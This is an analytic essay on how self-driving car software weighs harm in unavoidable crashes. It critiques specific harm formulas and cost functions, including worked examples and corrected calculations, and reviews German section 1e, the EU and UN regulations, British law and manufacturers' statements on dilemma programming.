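At 54 km/h, every collision counts as severe, so the exception in each profile applies. The altruistic car protects its own passengers and hits the young pedestrian, while the egoistic car protects the higher-ranked road users and hits the wall. At 27 km/h, hitting the wall or the pedestrian no longer counts as severe, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. Someone who chose altruism to protect children might not expect their car to hit one at 54 km/h.

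The thresholds also make the choice change abruptly. Suppose the small car isn't there, and the self-driving car would hit either the wall or the pedestrian at the same speed. Between 25 and 28 km/h, the car hits the wall under either profile. Just above 28 km/h, the altruistic car hits the pedestrian instead, although the passengers' risk from the wall has hardly risen. A formula that gave the passengers' risk gradually more weight as it increased would avoid this jump.

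Another problem is that the software compares the thresholds with the closing speed between the two vehicles. Evans and colleagues use this as delta-v, which normally means the change in one vehicle's own velocity. At the lower speed, the closing speed with the small car is 14.87 m/s, above the frontal threshold of 7.78, so they count that collision as severe for the self-driving car's passengers. But the passengers' calculated harm is only 5.10. Since the vulnerability constant is never below 1, their car's own delta-v can't be more than 5.10 m/s, which is below the threshold for a severe collision.

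This changes the altruistic car's choice. If hitting the small car isn't severe for the altruistic car's passengers, it becomes an option alongside the wall. Both manoeuvres leave the pedestrian with an expected harm of 0.56, and the rule breaks ties in favour of the car's own passengers. Their expected harm is 4.08 if they hit the small car and 4.86 if they hit the wall, so the altruistic car hits the small car. The people in the small car, including a child, then have an expected harm of 9.76 instead of zero. This doesn't affect the choice, because the rule uses only the expected harm to the highest-ranked road user and then to the altruistic car's own passengers.

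The vulnerability constant also does little to reflect vulnerability. In the faster simulation, the harm is 15.71 for a pedestrian struck at 14.1 m/s (about 51 km/h) and 15.80 for passengers who hit a wall at 14.2 m/s. The constant is about 1.11 for both, which corresponds to a 10% chance of a MAIS3+ injury. But in the British data, every pedestrian hit at 50 to 60 km/h was severely injured or died. This doesn't affect the choices in the simulation, because each profile compares a road user's harm only with the same road user's harm under other manoeuvres. In a formula that added harms together, the constant would give pedestrians too little weight.

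### Where qualifying returns

The harm calculation only measures harm, but the example ranking orders people by age. Among people outside the car, this order takes absolute priority over the amount of harm. As long as its passengers' risk isn't severe, an altruistic car would let a 40-year-old pedestrian die to make a ten-year-old pedestrian's bruise slightly smaller.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission rejects distinctions based on personal features. Under that rule, valences could probably distinguish only between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They also warn that age can enter the calculation twice. The same impact injures an old pedestrian more, which strengthens her claim, and a society that respects the old may also rank her higher. Some people surveyed about whom to spare may already be allowing for her frailty, in which case a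 designer who adds a frailty term counts it again.

Their theory was meant to leave the choice of criteria open, so the age ranking is an illustration and not a recommendation. That flexibility has a drawback, since the same software could rank people by income or occupation, both of which they mention as features that data could supply.

### Three ways of combining the same harms

In their paper from the same year, de Moura and colleagues left out valences and tried three other rules on the same measure of harm. The contractarian rule, which they based on Rawls, starts from the manoeuvre with the most equal expected harms, then reduces the largest harm if it can do so without increasing anyone else's. The utilitarian rule minimises the sum of the harms. The egalitarian rule is meant to combine a low total with an equal distribution.

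In the simulation, two pedestrians step into the road, the self-driving car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them, and an oncoming car appears directly in front of it. The self-driving car hits a pedestrian under all three rules, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule, 4 m/s under the contractarian rule and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian rule.

The egalitarian rule multiplies each road user's expected harm by the square of its distance from the average, then adds the results:

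$$C(a) = \sum_i \left(h_i - \bar{h}\right)^2 h_i$$

Two of the manoeuvres open to the car have the same steering, but in the second the car also accelerates.

| Manoeuvre | Self-driving car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Oncoming car | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0 | 0.735 | 50.00 |
| Accelerate | 0.431 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.824 | 46.05 |

Under the rule, the car accelerates, although this is worse for all four road users. It also makes their harms less equal, raising the standard deviation from 1.9 to 2.1. Accelerating still gives a lower value of the cost function because hitting the second pedestrian raises the average harm. The first pedestrian's harm then exceeds the average by less, and her contribution to the cost function falls from about 49 to 24.

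De Moura and colleagues note that this rule had worse consequences than the other two and suggest trying a different measure of inequality. Leben revised his tie-break to avoid a milder version of this fault. A designer could rule out accelerating here by adding a constraint against any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than another.

In the simulation, planning two seconds ahead took 60 seconds of computing, and adding one more step took 802 seconds. Faster hardware and better search methods would reduce these times, but a real car has to finish the calculation in a fraction of a second.

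### Valences in ordinary driving

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues argue that cars don't make ethical decisions. They imagine a machine that spontaneously hands out coffee, but only to young men. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet people would rightly call the result discriminatory. In their view, the moral responsibility lies with the people who design and deploy such a machine, who must build in limits on the harm it can do.

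Despite the title, this proposal uses valences more widely than the earlier one. The 2020 planner gave every collision in ordinary driving the same penalty and used valences only in dilemmas. In the 2023 proposal, the penalty for hitting a road user, or driving close to one, depends on a weight that reflects that person's valence, so on every journey the car keeps further away from people with stronger claims.

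If the designers base the weights on how easily people get hurt, the car behaves much like a careful driver who gives cyclists extra room. If they use the example ranking from 2020, the car leaves less room for a 40-year-old pedestrian than for a 17-year-old, so the 40-year-old bears a little more risk each time a car passes. Age then affects far more people than it would under a rule that applied only in rare crashes. Evans and colleagues say that valences should reflect matters such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not a person's popularity, but their possible criteria still include age groups and gender.

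For dilemmas, one of their rules minimises a weighted sum of expected harms:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to minimise } \sum_i w_i \, h_i(a)$$

A ranking that puts children first doesn't establish whether a child's weight, $w$, should be 1.1 or 10, and the difference can change what the car does. In the worked example, with deaths as the measure of harm, swerving into the child cyclist has a weighted harm of $0.7w$ and hitting the wall has a harm of 0.8, so the car hits the wall if $w$ is above $0.8/0.7$, or about 1.14. Evans and colleagues suggest defining standard cases with the desired results and finding weights that produce them, but someone still has to decide which results are desirable.

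Their contractarian rule has more constraints. The car must obey traffic law even in a dilemma, and it may not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. It therefore would not be allowed to endanger a bystander by driving on to the pavement, however many people were in the road. Within those limits, the car minimises the largest expected harm to any one person, as long as everyone else's expected harm stays below a danger threshold.

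### Passengers and pedestrians on one scale

Delta-v is a poor way to compare harm to a passenger with harm to a pedestrian, because a car's structure absorbs much of the impact for the people inside. For passengers, Pickering and Burnham predicted how far the front of the car would crumple. Beyond 0.59 metres, the damage reaches the passenger compartment. For pedestrians, they used impact speed.

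They then placed both measurements on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave each level a cost equal to the square of its factorial: 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. If a measurement falls between two levels, the software takes a weighted average of their costs. It then multiplies by the number of people, giving everyone equal value.

In their main example, a car with two occupants is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 10 metres from a rigid barrier in its lane. It can brake and hit the barrier, or brake and steer into two pedestrians. Either way, it hits at 17.3 m/s. This speed is about 37% of the way from level 3 to level 4 on the pedestrian scale, so the cost for two pedestrians is

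$$2 \times (0.6255 \times 36 + 0.3745 \times 576) = 476$$

The car would crumple by 0.687 metres, about 71% of the way from level 3 to level 4. The published cost for the two occupants is 390, so the car hits the barrier. But this figure doesn't follow from the formula, because the calculation swaps the shares of the two levels. With the shares the right way round, the cost is

$$2 \times (0.2946 \times 36 + 0.7054 \times 576) = 834$$

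The car should then steer into the two pedestrians. It should steer even into three, with a score of 715, and hit the barrier only if there were four. The slip reverses the result of the main example.

The squared factorials also affect who gets hit. One person injured at level 4 counts as much as 16 people at level 3. Pickering and Burnham chose this ratio to make the car avoid severe crashes, not because injury data supported it. With ordinary factorials, the harm score would be 38.2 for three pedestrians and 37.4 for the two occupants, so the car would hit the barrier.

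They compared this rule with one that always stays on course. In their 15 cases with two occupants, the costs totalled 1,531 for the cost-minimising rule and 2,150 for the other. A rule that picks the lowest cost in each case can never have a higher total than another rule, whatever the costs measure, so the lower total is not independent evidence that fewer people would be hurt.

### The Munich framework

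A team at the Technical University of Munich wanted a planner that would work in all traffic, not only in dilemmas. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) criticised the trolley problem for treating outcomes as certain and offering only two options. A car can choose from a continuous range of paths, and its software can compare many of them. The team also objected that trolley cases often leave out how the danger arose, which may matter for deciding who should bear it.

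They rejected a planner based only on strict rules, since it would ignore probabilities and need a rule for every unusual case. They also doubted that a car should be allowed to make one person worse off whenever others gain more. Their alternative, like Goodall's risk management, compares risks, meaning expected harm. Their cost function combines three aims: low overall risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment of people.

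A simplified version, which is not their exact equation, shows how these aims interact:

$$J(a) = w_T \sum_i R_i(a) + w_E \, D(a) + w_M \max_i R_i(a)$$

Here $R_i(a)$ is person $i$'s risk under manoeuvre $a$, and $D(a)$ is the average difference between two people's risks. In the worked example, with death as the only harm, the three terms are:

| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Average difference | Highest risk | Cost if all weights are 1 |
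|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, three pedestrians | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 1.38 |
| Swerve left, one cyclist | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.7 | 1.68 |
| Swerve right, one passenger | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.92 |

With equal weights, the car drives into the three pedestrians, as it would under maximin. If the weight on total risk is more than 2.5 times each of the other weights, it swerves into the cyclist.

In Keeling's bus stop case, maximin steers the car into the queue, but this formula does so only if equality and the highest risk each count about 170 times as much as total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues cited Keeling's cases as challenges for their framework to overcome.

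The equality term has to be combined with the other two. On its own, it favors exposing all five people to a 90% risk of death over exposing the cyclist alone to a 70% risk, because the first option gives everyone the same risk. The total penalizes that option heavily, but only if the programmer gives the total enough weight.

A planner of this kind answers several of the earlier objections. It uses probabilities, so it doesn't require the certainty that Nyholm and Smids found unrealistic. It also covers the small everyday choices that make up the statistical trolley problem. And it has no separate dilemma mode for a false alarm to trigger. A falsely detected pedestrian can still make the car brake or steer needlessly, but the planner weights the detection by the probability the sensors assign to it.

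But the framework doesn't settle the dispute over the weights. Whoever sets $w_T$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ decides whether the car in the worked example hits the cyclist or the pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on whether owners or a common standard should determine a car's ethical settings, and wanted the framework to allow either.

### Risk from other people's point of view

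Risk planners usually calculate the danger of a collision from the self-driving car's side. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this can overlook the danger to others. They criticise an earlier planner that minimises risk according to four ethical principles. Its designers defended it as distributing risk fairly, but other critics had already complained that some of the principles could directly conflict. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner ignores differences between the two sides of a possible collision.

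Such differences have two causes. A collision can injure one person more than another, as when the front of one car hits the driver's door of another. One side may also have less information than the other. A self-driving car overtaking through a driver's blind spot has data on both vehicles' positions, but the driver may not know the car is there. She may therefore be alarmed when it cuts in, even if the move appears safe from the car's data.

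Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each other road user $o$. One is the car's own risk from a collision with that road user, $R_{\text{car},o}$, and the other is that road user's risk from a collision with the car, $R_{o,\text{car}}$. Leaving out the adjustment for how far ahead each risk lies, the costs for $N$ other road users are

$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o R_{\text{car},o}, \qquad J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o R_{o,\text{car}}, \qquad J_{\text{coll}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}} + J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

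An egoistic car minimises the first cost, an altruistic car the second and a collective car the third. All three also try to keep to their route and speed. The egoistic and altruistic cars correspond to the two ends of the ethical knob, and the collective car to the middle. The formula bases a collision's severity on the vehicles' speeds and the angle between them. It therefore doesn't rank people by age or count passengers, so a full minibus has no more weight than a car with one person in it.

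Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the three versions on 683 simulated scenarios of turning at a T-junction, merging and driving on a highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic car and three times each with the altruistic and collective cars, with other road users having low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do.

Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car lowered the average risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The combined risk cost, compared directly, was equal or lower with the collective car at every level of uncertainty. This can't be inferred from the percentages alone because they have different baselines, and an 8% rise in a large risk can outweigh a 20% fall in a small one.

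The altruistic car, which gave its passengers no weight, did worst on the combined cost. It took on much more risk than the collective car without consistently making others much safer. At the T-junction, it even came closer to other vehicles than the egoistic car did, averaging 3.6 to 4.0 metres from the nearest one, compared with 4.1.

At the T-junction, the collective car often waited for an approaching vehicle that the egoistic car turned in front of, yet it covered only about 1% less distance on average. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. The software penalises manoeuvres that other people would find hard to predict, which Tolksdorf and colleagues compare to self-reflection.

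### What the simulations leave out

In those scenarios, the other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the self-driving car. This matters especially for a study about what other drivers expect. A real driver who sees a car merging into a narrow gap may brake, making the manoeuvre safer, or speed up to close the gap. A driver surprised by a car coming out of her blind spot may swerve into another lane. The simulation omits these reactions, so it can't establish whether driving more predictably would prevent crashes.

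Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because researchers have only begun to model how people predict a self-driving car's movements. Their finding that the car should wait when others can't predict its movements depends partly on those settings. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were variations on the T-junction, a proportion that doesn't reflect how often real drivers meet one.

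The earlier simulations also simplified the car's task in other ways. Evans and colleagues assumed that the car knew every road user's position perfectly, and they gave each manoeuvre a fixed chance of success, regardless of the road surface or tyres. If the road were wet or a pedestrian were hidden, the same formula could result in a different person being hit.

These tests all measured the costs that the software itself calculates, not injuries, so a mistake in the harm formula affects both the car's choice and the score it receives. Researchers could check the injury predictions against detailed records of real crashes, but Evans and colleagues found that public databases often lack impact speed, collision direction and vehicle type.

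Tolksdorf and colleagues leave collisions between other road users out of the score, even if the self-driving car causes them. In Lin's case of the car waiting at a crossing, their planner would add nothing to the score for harm to the children if the car moved out of the pickup truck's way and let the truck hit them.

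## What regulators and manufacturers have adopted, 2017 to 2026

Geisslinger and colleagues left open whether car owners or a common standard should determine a planner's ethical settings. Germany had begun work on a common standard some years earlier. In 2016 its transport minister appointed 14 experts to an ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules the following June.

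### The German commission's rules

The commission wanted manufacturers to prevent dilemmas. It said cars should drive defensively and engineers should use every technical means available, from better brakes and sensors to warning signals for people at risk. Like Bendel, it also suggested keeping the cars to surroundings they can handle.

For accidents that are still unavoidable, it set four rules:

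1. Human life comes first. The software must accept damage to property or harm to animals if that prevents injury to people.
2. The software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
3. Nobody may offset victims against one another.
4. People who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't.

The commission added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

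The second rule bans *Qualifizierung*, the German original's term for distinguishing between victims by personal characteristics (Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren, 2017). It excludes every formula that weights victims by age or health, whatever the public prefers.

The commission admitted that the first rule can go wrong. A car that hits a road tanker to avoid injuring a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city. To follow the rule consistently, the software would have to predict the injuries caused by property damage. The commission kept the simple version because engineers can build it and, in most cases, it should reduce accidents the most. Gerdes and Thornton had defended their ranking of obstacles in much the same way.

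The commission doubted that any program for choosing between one life and another could be beyond ethical question. German courts may excuse a driver who kills one person to save others, but they decide afterwards, based on the particular circumstances. The commission thought programmers couldn't readily turn such verdicts into general instructions written beforehand. It wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from real accidents.

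### Reducing victims without offsetting them

The third rule seems to conflict with the sentence about general programming. A car that minimises the number of victims will sometimes hit one person to spare several, which looks like offsetting.

The commission relied on the ex ante argument and had heard Nida-Rümelin, one of the argument's authors, as an expert. If a program lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", it was also in its later victims' interest before anyone could identify them. A commission member gave the same reason in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich. In the 2006 hijacked-plane case, the passengers are real people whom the state can identify, while general programming does not classify its victims beforehand.

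The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination. If an infection kills ten people in 100,000 and the vaccine kills one, everyone is safer with the vaccine, although it will kill somebody. The comparison holds as long as nobody knows who that will be. If the vaccine killed only people with a known allergy, they would have good reason to refuse it, just as the cyclists in the imaginary town do with the swerving rule. Vaccination also has no equivalent of the last second before a crash, when the software detects a particular cyclist and steers towards her.

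"Equal measure" also needs a definition, because the commission didn't specify whether it means an equal proportional or an equal absolute reduction in risk. Suppose a program lowers the annual risk of death from 40 to 20 in a million for pedestrians and from 10 to 5 in a million for car passengers. Both risks fall by half, but the absolute reduction is four times as large for pedestrians. The commission's argument from everyone's interests requires only the weaker condition that the program lowers everybody's risk by some amount.

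Timing alone can't reconcile the two statements, because writing a general program and deciding what the car does in a particular crash are not separate acts. A car programmed to minimise deaths swerves into the child in the worked example. The commission rejected that result, holding that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others, even in an emergency, and that individuals have no duty to sacrifice themselves.

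The statements fit together better if counting applies only among people who are already in danger. The commission considered this possibility, and thought it reasonable to demand the action that kills the fewest people when several lives are under immediate threat. Suppose a car with failed brakes is sliding towards four people on a crossing. If it goes straight, it will hit all four. If it steers slightly left, it will hit only two of them and endanger nobody else. Steering left reduces the number of victims without making anyone worse off.

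In a harder case, each of the four faces a 30% risk of death, and steering left would raise one person's risk to 60% while removing the danger to the other three. Expected deaths would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. All four were already in danger, but the car would double one person's risk to protect the others. The commission acknowledged it had not reached a consensus on such situations and asked for further research.

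On this reading, no manoeuvre in the worked example is clearly acceptable. The cyclist is safe until the car turns, so hitting her sacrifices one person to save three. Hitting the wall imposes a sacrifice on the passenger that the commission thought nobody owes. Driving straight on protects the passenger, who helps create the risk, but hits three pedestrians, who may count as uninvolved. The commission never defined "uninvolved", so it is also unclear whether the fourth rule protects a cyclist on the road.

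The commission regarded any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, but did not conclude that manufacturers would always be liable. It compared crash software to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The airbag's manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to reduce the risk. But the airbag kills because it malfunctions, whereas a car that hits a cyclist to minimise deaths is working as its designers intended.

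### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The federal government responded in August 2017 with an action plan that promised a binding legal framework for programming cars (Bundesregierung, 2017). The plan named three principles: avoid dilemmas as far as possible, put preventing injury before preventing property damage, and never classify people by personal features. This list left out the ban on offsetting victims, but the government's summary of the commission's findings included it as a condition on any general programming to reduce injuries.

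The law followed in 2021. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), added a section 1e to the Road Traffic Act for cars that drive without a driver in approved areas. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

1. Its designers must have built it to avoid and reduce harm.
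2. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, and protecting human life has the highest priority.
3. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it may not apply any further weighting based on personal features.

These requirements neither permit nor forbid counting victims. The number of people in a group isn't a personal feature, and a manufacturer could argue that hitting fewer people reduces harm. An opponent could answer that, according to the government's explanation of the bill, any rule for dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, the two rights on which the 2006 ruling was based. In the same explanation, the government tells manufacturers to take account of the points the commission raised, but specifies only the priority of life and the ban on personal features.

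The government kept the section general because it thought that nobody could evaluate every possible dilemma in advance and that a list of cases would always have gaps. It therefore set limits and let programmers choose within them.

The table applies the bill's wording to formulas from the worked example. It is an interpretation, since the bill doesn't mention any of them.

| Formula | Manoeuvre in the example | Compatible with section 1e? |
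|---|---|---|
| Minimise lost life-years | Right, into the wall | No, because it weights deaths by age |
| Minimise expected deaths | Left, into the cyclist | Not expressly forbidden, but open to challenge on grounds of dignity |
| Maximin on survival chances | Straight on, into the pedestrians | Not expressly forbidden |
| Gerdes and Thornton's three rules | Right, into the wall | Doubtful, because they ignore the danger to the passenger's life |
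| Ethical knob | Depends on the setting | Unclear, because a seat in the car is not obviously a personal feature |

The section also rules out the age ranking that Evans and colleagues used as an example, and any calculation that lets enough property damage outweigh a life. Schnyder's formula breaks the first rule if it included age and health, and the second if its weights were finite.

It is less clear whether software may use age to predict injury. The commission banned any distinction by personal features, which would seem to cover an estimate that a 70-year-old driver is more likely to die than a 20-year-old. The bill bans only weighting, so a manufacturer could argue that a higher probability of death is a prediction and doesn't value anyone's life differently. If a court rejected that argument, the software would have to use the same risk for both drivers.

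### How the German law treats rules and records

Gerdes and Thornton wanted a car to weigh traffic laws against its other goals, so that it could cross a lane boundary to get round an obstacle. The German law is stricter. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can approve it. The government's example is using the oncoming lane to pass a crashed vehicle.

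The supervisor cannot help in a dilemma, because the car must deal with sudden disturbances on its own. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself into a safe state. This provision resembles the commission's fourth rule.

Checking whether a car obeys section 1e may be difficult. The manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the technical requirements, and the government was willing to accept this declaration for a transitional period where the authorities can't yet test a requirement. The declaration might therefore be the only evidence that a car doesn't weight people by age.

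The bill also requires the keeper of the car to store data about accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The list includes the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version, but doesn't expressly include the harm that the software predicted for each manoeuvre or the weights it used. Investigators could establish from the data that a car swerved towards a cyclist, but they might need the manufacturer's help to find out why.

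### European, UN and British rules

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains the recommendations of an independent expert group chaired by Bonnefon. The group approached dilemmas differently from the German commission. It thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash might be impossible, but that this behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from the way the car distributes risk all the time to make roads safer and protect different kinds of road user more equally. The statistical trolley and the Munich planner are based on the same idea.

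The group also recommended that cars help to correct existing inequalities, for example by leaving more room for cyclists, who suffer more harm than they cause. The German condition that programming must reduce everyone's risk in equal measure would prevent such corrections if applied strictly. Suppose cyclists face an annual risk of 40 in a million and car passengers 10 in a million. Lowering both by 5 in a million leaves the gap at 30 in a million, and closing it requires lowering the cyclists' risk by more than the passengers'.

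The European Union made some of these ideas binding in August 2022, with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Like the German law, it forbids weighting by personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable. A car also may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside. Under the regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The regulation has no rule on whether five lives count for more than one.

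The requirement about people outside the car answers a question that the German bill left open. It rules out any setting of the ethical knob above 0.5. In the worked example this makes no difference, since the car hits the cyclist at the impartial setting too. But suppose the wall carried a 50% risk of death for the passenger. The two manoeuvres would then cost the same when

$$0.5w = 0.7(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{0.7}{1.2} \approx 0.58$$

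A car set to 0.6 would hit the cyclist, and one set to 0.5 would hit the wall.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another. This duty to avoid collisions doesn't cover cases where avoiding one would cause another, which are exactly the cases where a harm formula would have something to compare. The regulation also requires the system to minimise risks to passengers and other road users, but it gives no method for weighing one group's risk against the other's.

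In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The government began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025. The Act itself contains no rule for dilemmas.

A standard of this kind limits total harm but does little to control who bears it. In the earlier example of a fleet passing cyclists, one lane position led to 60 deaths a year and the other led to 58, but the second killed ten more cyclists. If careful and competent drivers would have caused 100 deaths a year on the same roads, both positions would meet the standard.

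### What the companies have said

In October 2016, a week after the German commission first met, the magazine *Car and Driver* published remarks by Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz. Asked about dilemma situations, he advised engineers to "save the one in the car" if that was the one person they knew they could save. Many readers took this to mean that Mercedes cars would run over pedestrians to protect their owners. Daimler, the parent company, replied that the magazine had misrepresented him, that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives, and that the company had made no decision in favour of passengers.

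Von Hugo argued that the car has some control over what happens to its passengers, but that no one can know what will happen to the people outside after the car is sacrificed. That uncertainty is a good reason to doubt estimates about people outside the car, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. Suppose driving on leaves the passenger safe and kills a pedestrian with a probability of 0.6, while hitting a wall kills the passenger with a probability of 0.5. A car that minimises expected deaths hits the wall, even though driving on would certainly save the passenger. An engineer who prefers the certain rescue has to give the passenger extra weight.

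The German commission, which included a member of Daimler's board, later took a position between the two. It held that protecting oneself does not automatically come second to protecting innocent people, so a car is not obliged to drive its passenger into a wall. But it also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't, which limits what the car may do to save its passenger.

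More recent company publications focus on crash rates. In 2025, Waymo researchers compared the company's robotaxis with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries.

These are large reductions for people outside the car, but they do not show how the software chooses when a crash is unavoidable, because they compare robotaxis with human drivers. Measuring the effect of a harm formula would require comparing the same robotaxis with and without it. Waymo's engineers have estimated the risk of serious injury when testing their software on reconstructed crashes, but this does not establish whether the car compares such estimates while driving. A company may program its cars to do so without publishing it.

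In 2024, Tesla announced that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of explicit code in its software for city streets. Such a network could learn to protect some people more than others without anyone programming explicit weights, as in Goodall's example of software that learns from legal settlements.

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has published a set of explicit rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They include rules on following distance, right of way and driving in poor visibility. The last rule in the set requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Like the UN regulation, it does not specify what the car should do when every option causes a crash.

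### Exceptional driving principles

Gerdes later worked with colleagues at Stanford and Ford on an alternative to comparing victims. Their "exceptional driving principles" begin with the duties that road users already owe one another under traffic law and court decisions. In ordinary driving, a car follows the traffic rules. It may break one, such as by crossing a double line, if this prevents a collision and doesn't violate its duty of care to anyone else. If someone else's mistake makes a collision unavoidable, the car reduces the severity as much as it can without shifting the danger to a third person.

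This differs from the three collision rules that Gerdes and Thornton proposed, in which the type of obstacle determined the response. Under this approach, a cyclist has a claim to her lane because the law gives her one, whatever else the car could hit. The approach also offers an answer to who chose the rule, since legislatures and courts developed these duties in public and already apply them to every human driver.

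The main objection is that respecting a duty can leave more people hurt. Suppose five pedestrians cross against a red light. The car brakes but can't stop in time, and each pedestrian has a 30% risk of death. It could instead swerve into a cyclist who is riding lawfully in her own lane and would have a 50% risk of death. Staying in the lane leads to 1.5 expected deaths and swerving leads to 0.5, so respecting the duty to the cyclist adds one expected death. With 20 pedestrians it would add 5.5, and the principles would still forbid the swerve.

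A defender can reply that the cyclist has done nothing to lose her protection, and that people can use the roads safely only if they can rely on others to follow the rules. This is persuasive when five adults have knowingly taken a risk, but weaker if the five are small children or if a faulty signal showed them a green light. A drafter could allow the swerve above some number of victims, but would then have to choose the number and would be counting victims again.

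The principles also give less guidance when nobody outside the car has made a mistake. In the worked example, the danger comes from the car's own brakes, and the car owes a duty of care to the pedestrians, the cyclist and the passenger. The passenger may have hired the car five minutes earlier and is no more to blame for the brakes than the child on the bicycle, though some people would conclude that he should bear the risk because he is using the car.

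Even where the duties are clear, the software needs numbers to apply them. Almost any swerve carries some risk to a third person, so the duty has to become a constraint such as

$$p_j(a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every third person } j$$

where $p_j(a)$ is the probability that manoeuvre $a$ seriously injures that person and $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk that the duty of care allows. Suppose a swerve would save a pedestrian who would otherwise almost certainly die, but carries a 2% risk for a cyclist. The car swerves if $\varepsilon$ is 5% and lets the pedestrian die if it is 1%. Courts can decide after a crash whether a driver took reasonable care without ever naming such a figure, but a programmer has to enter one before the car leaves the factory.
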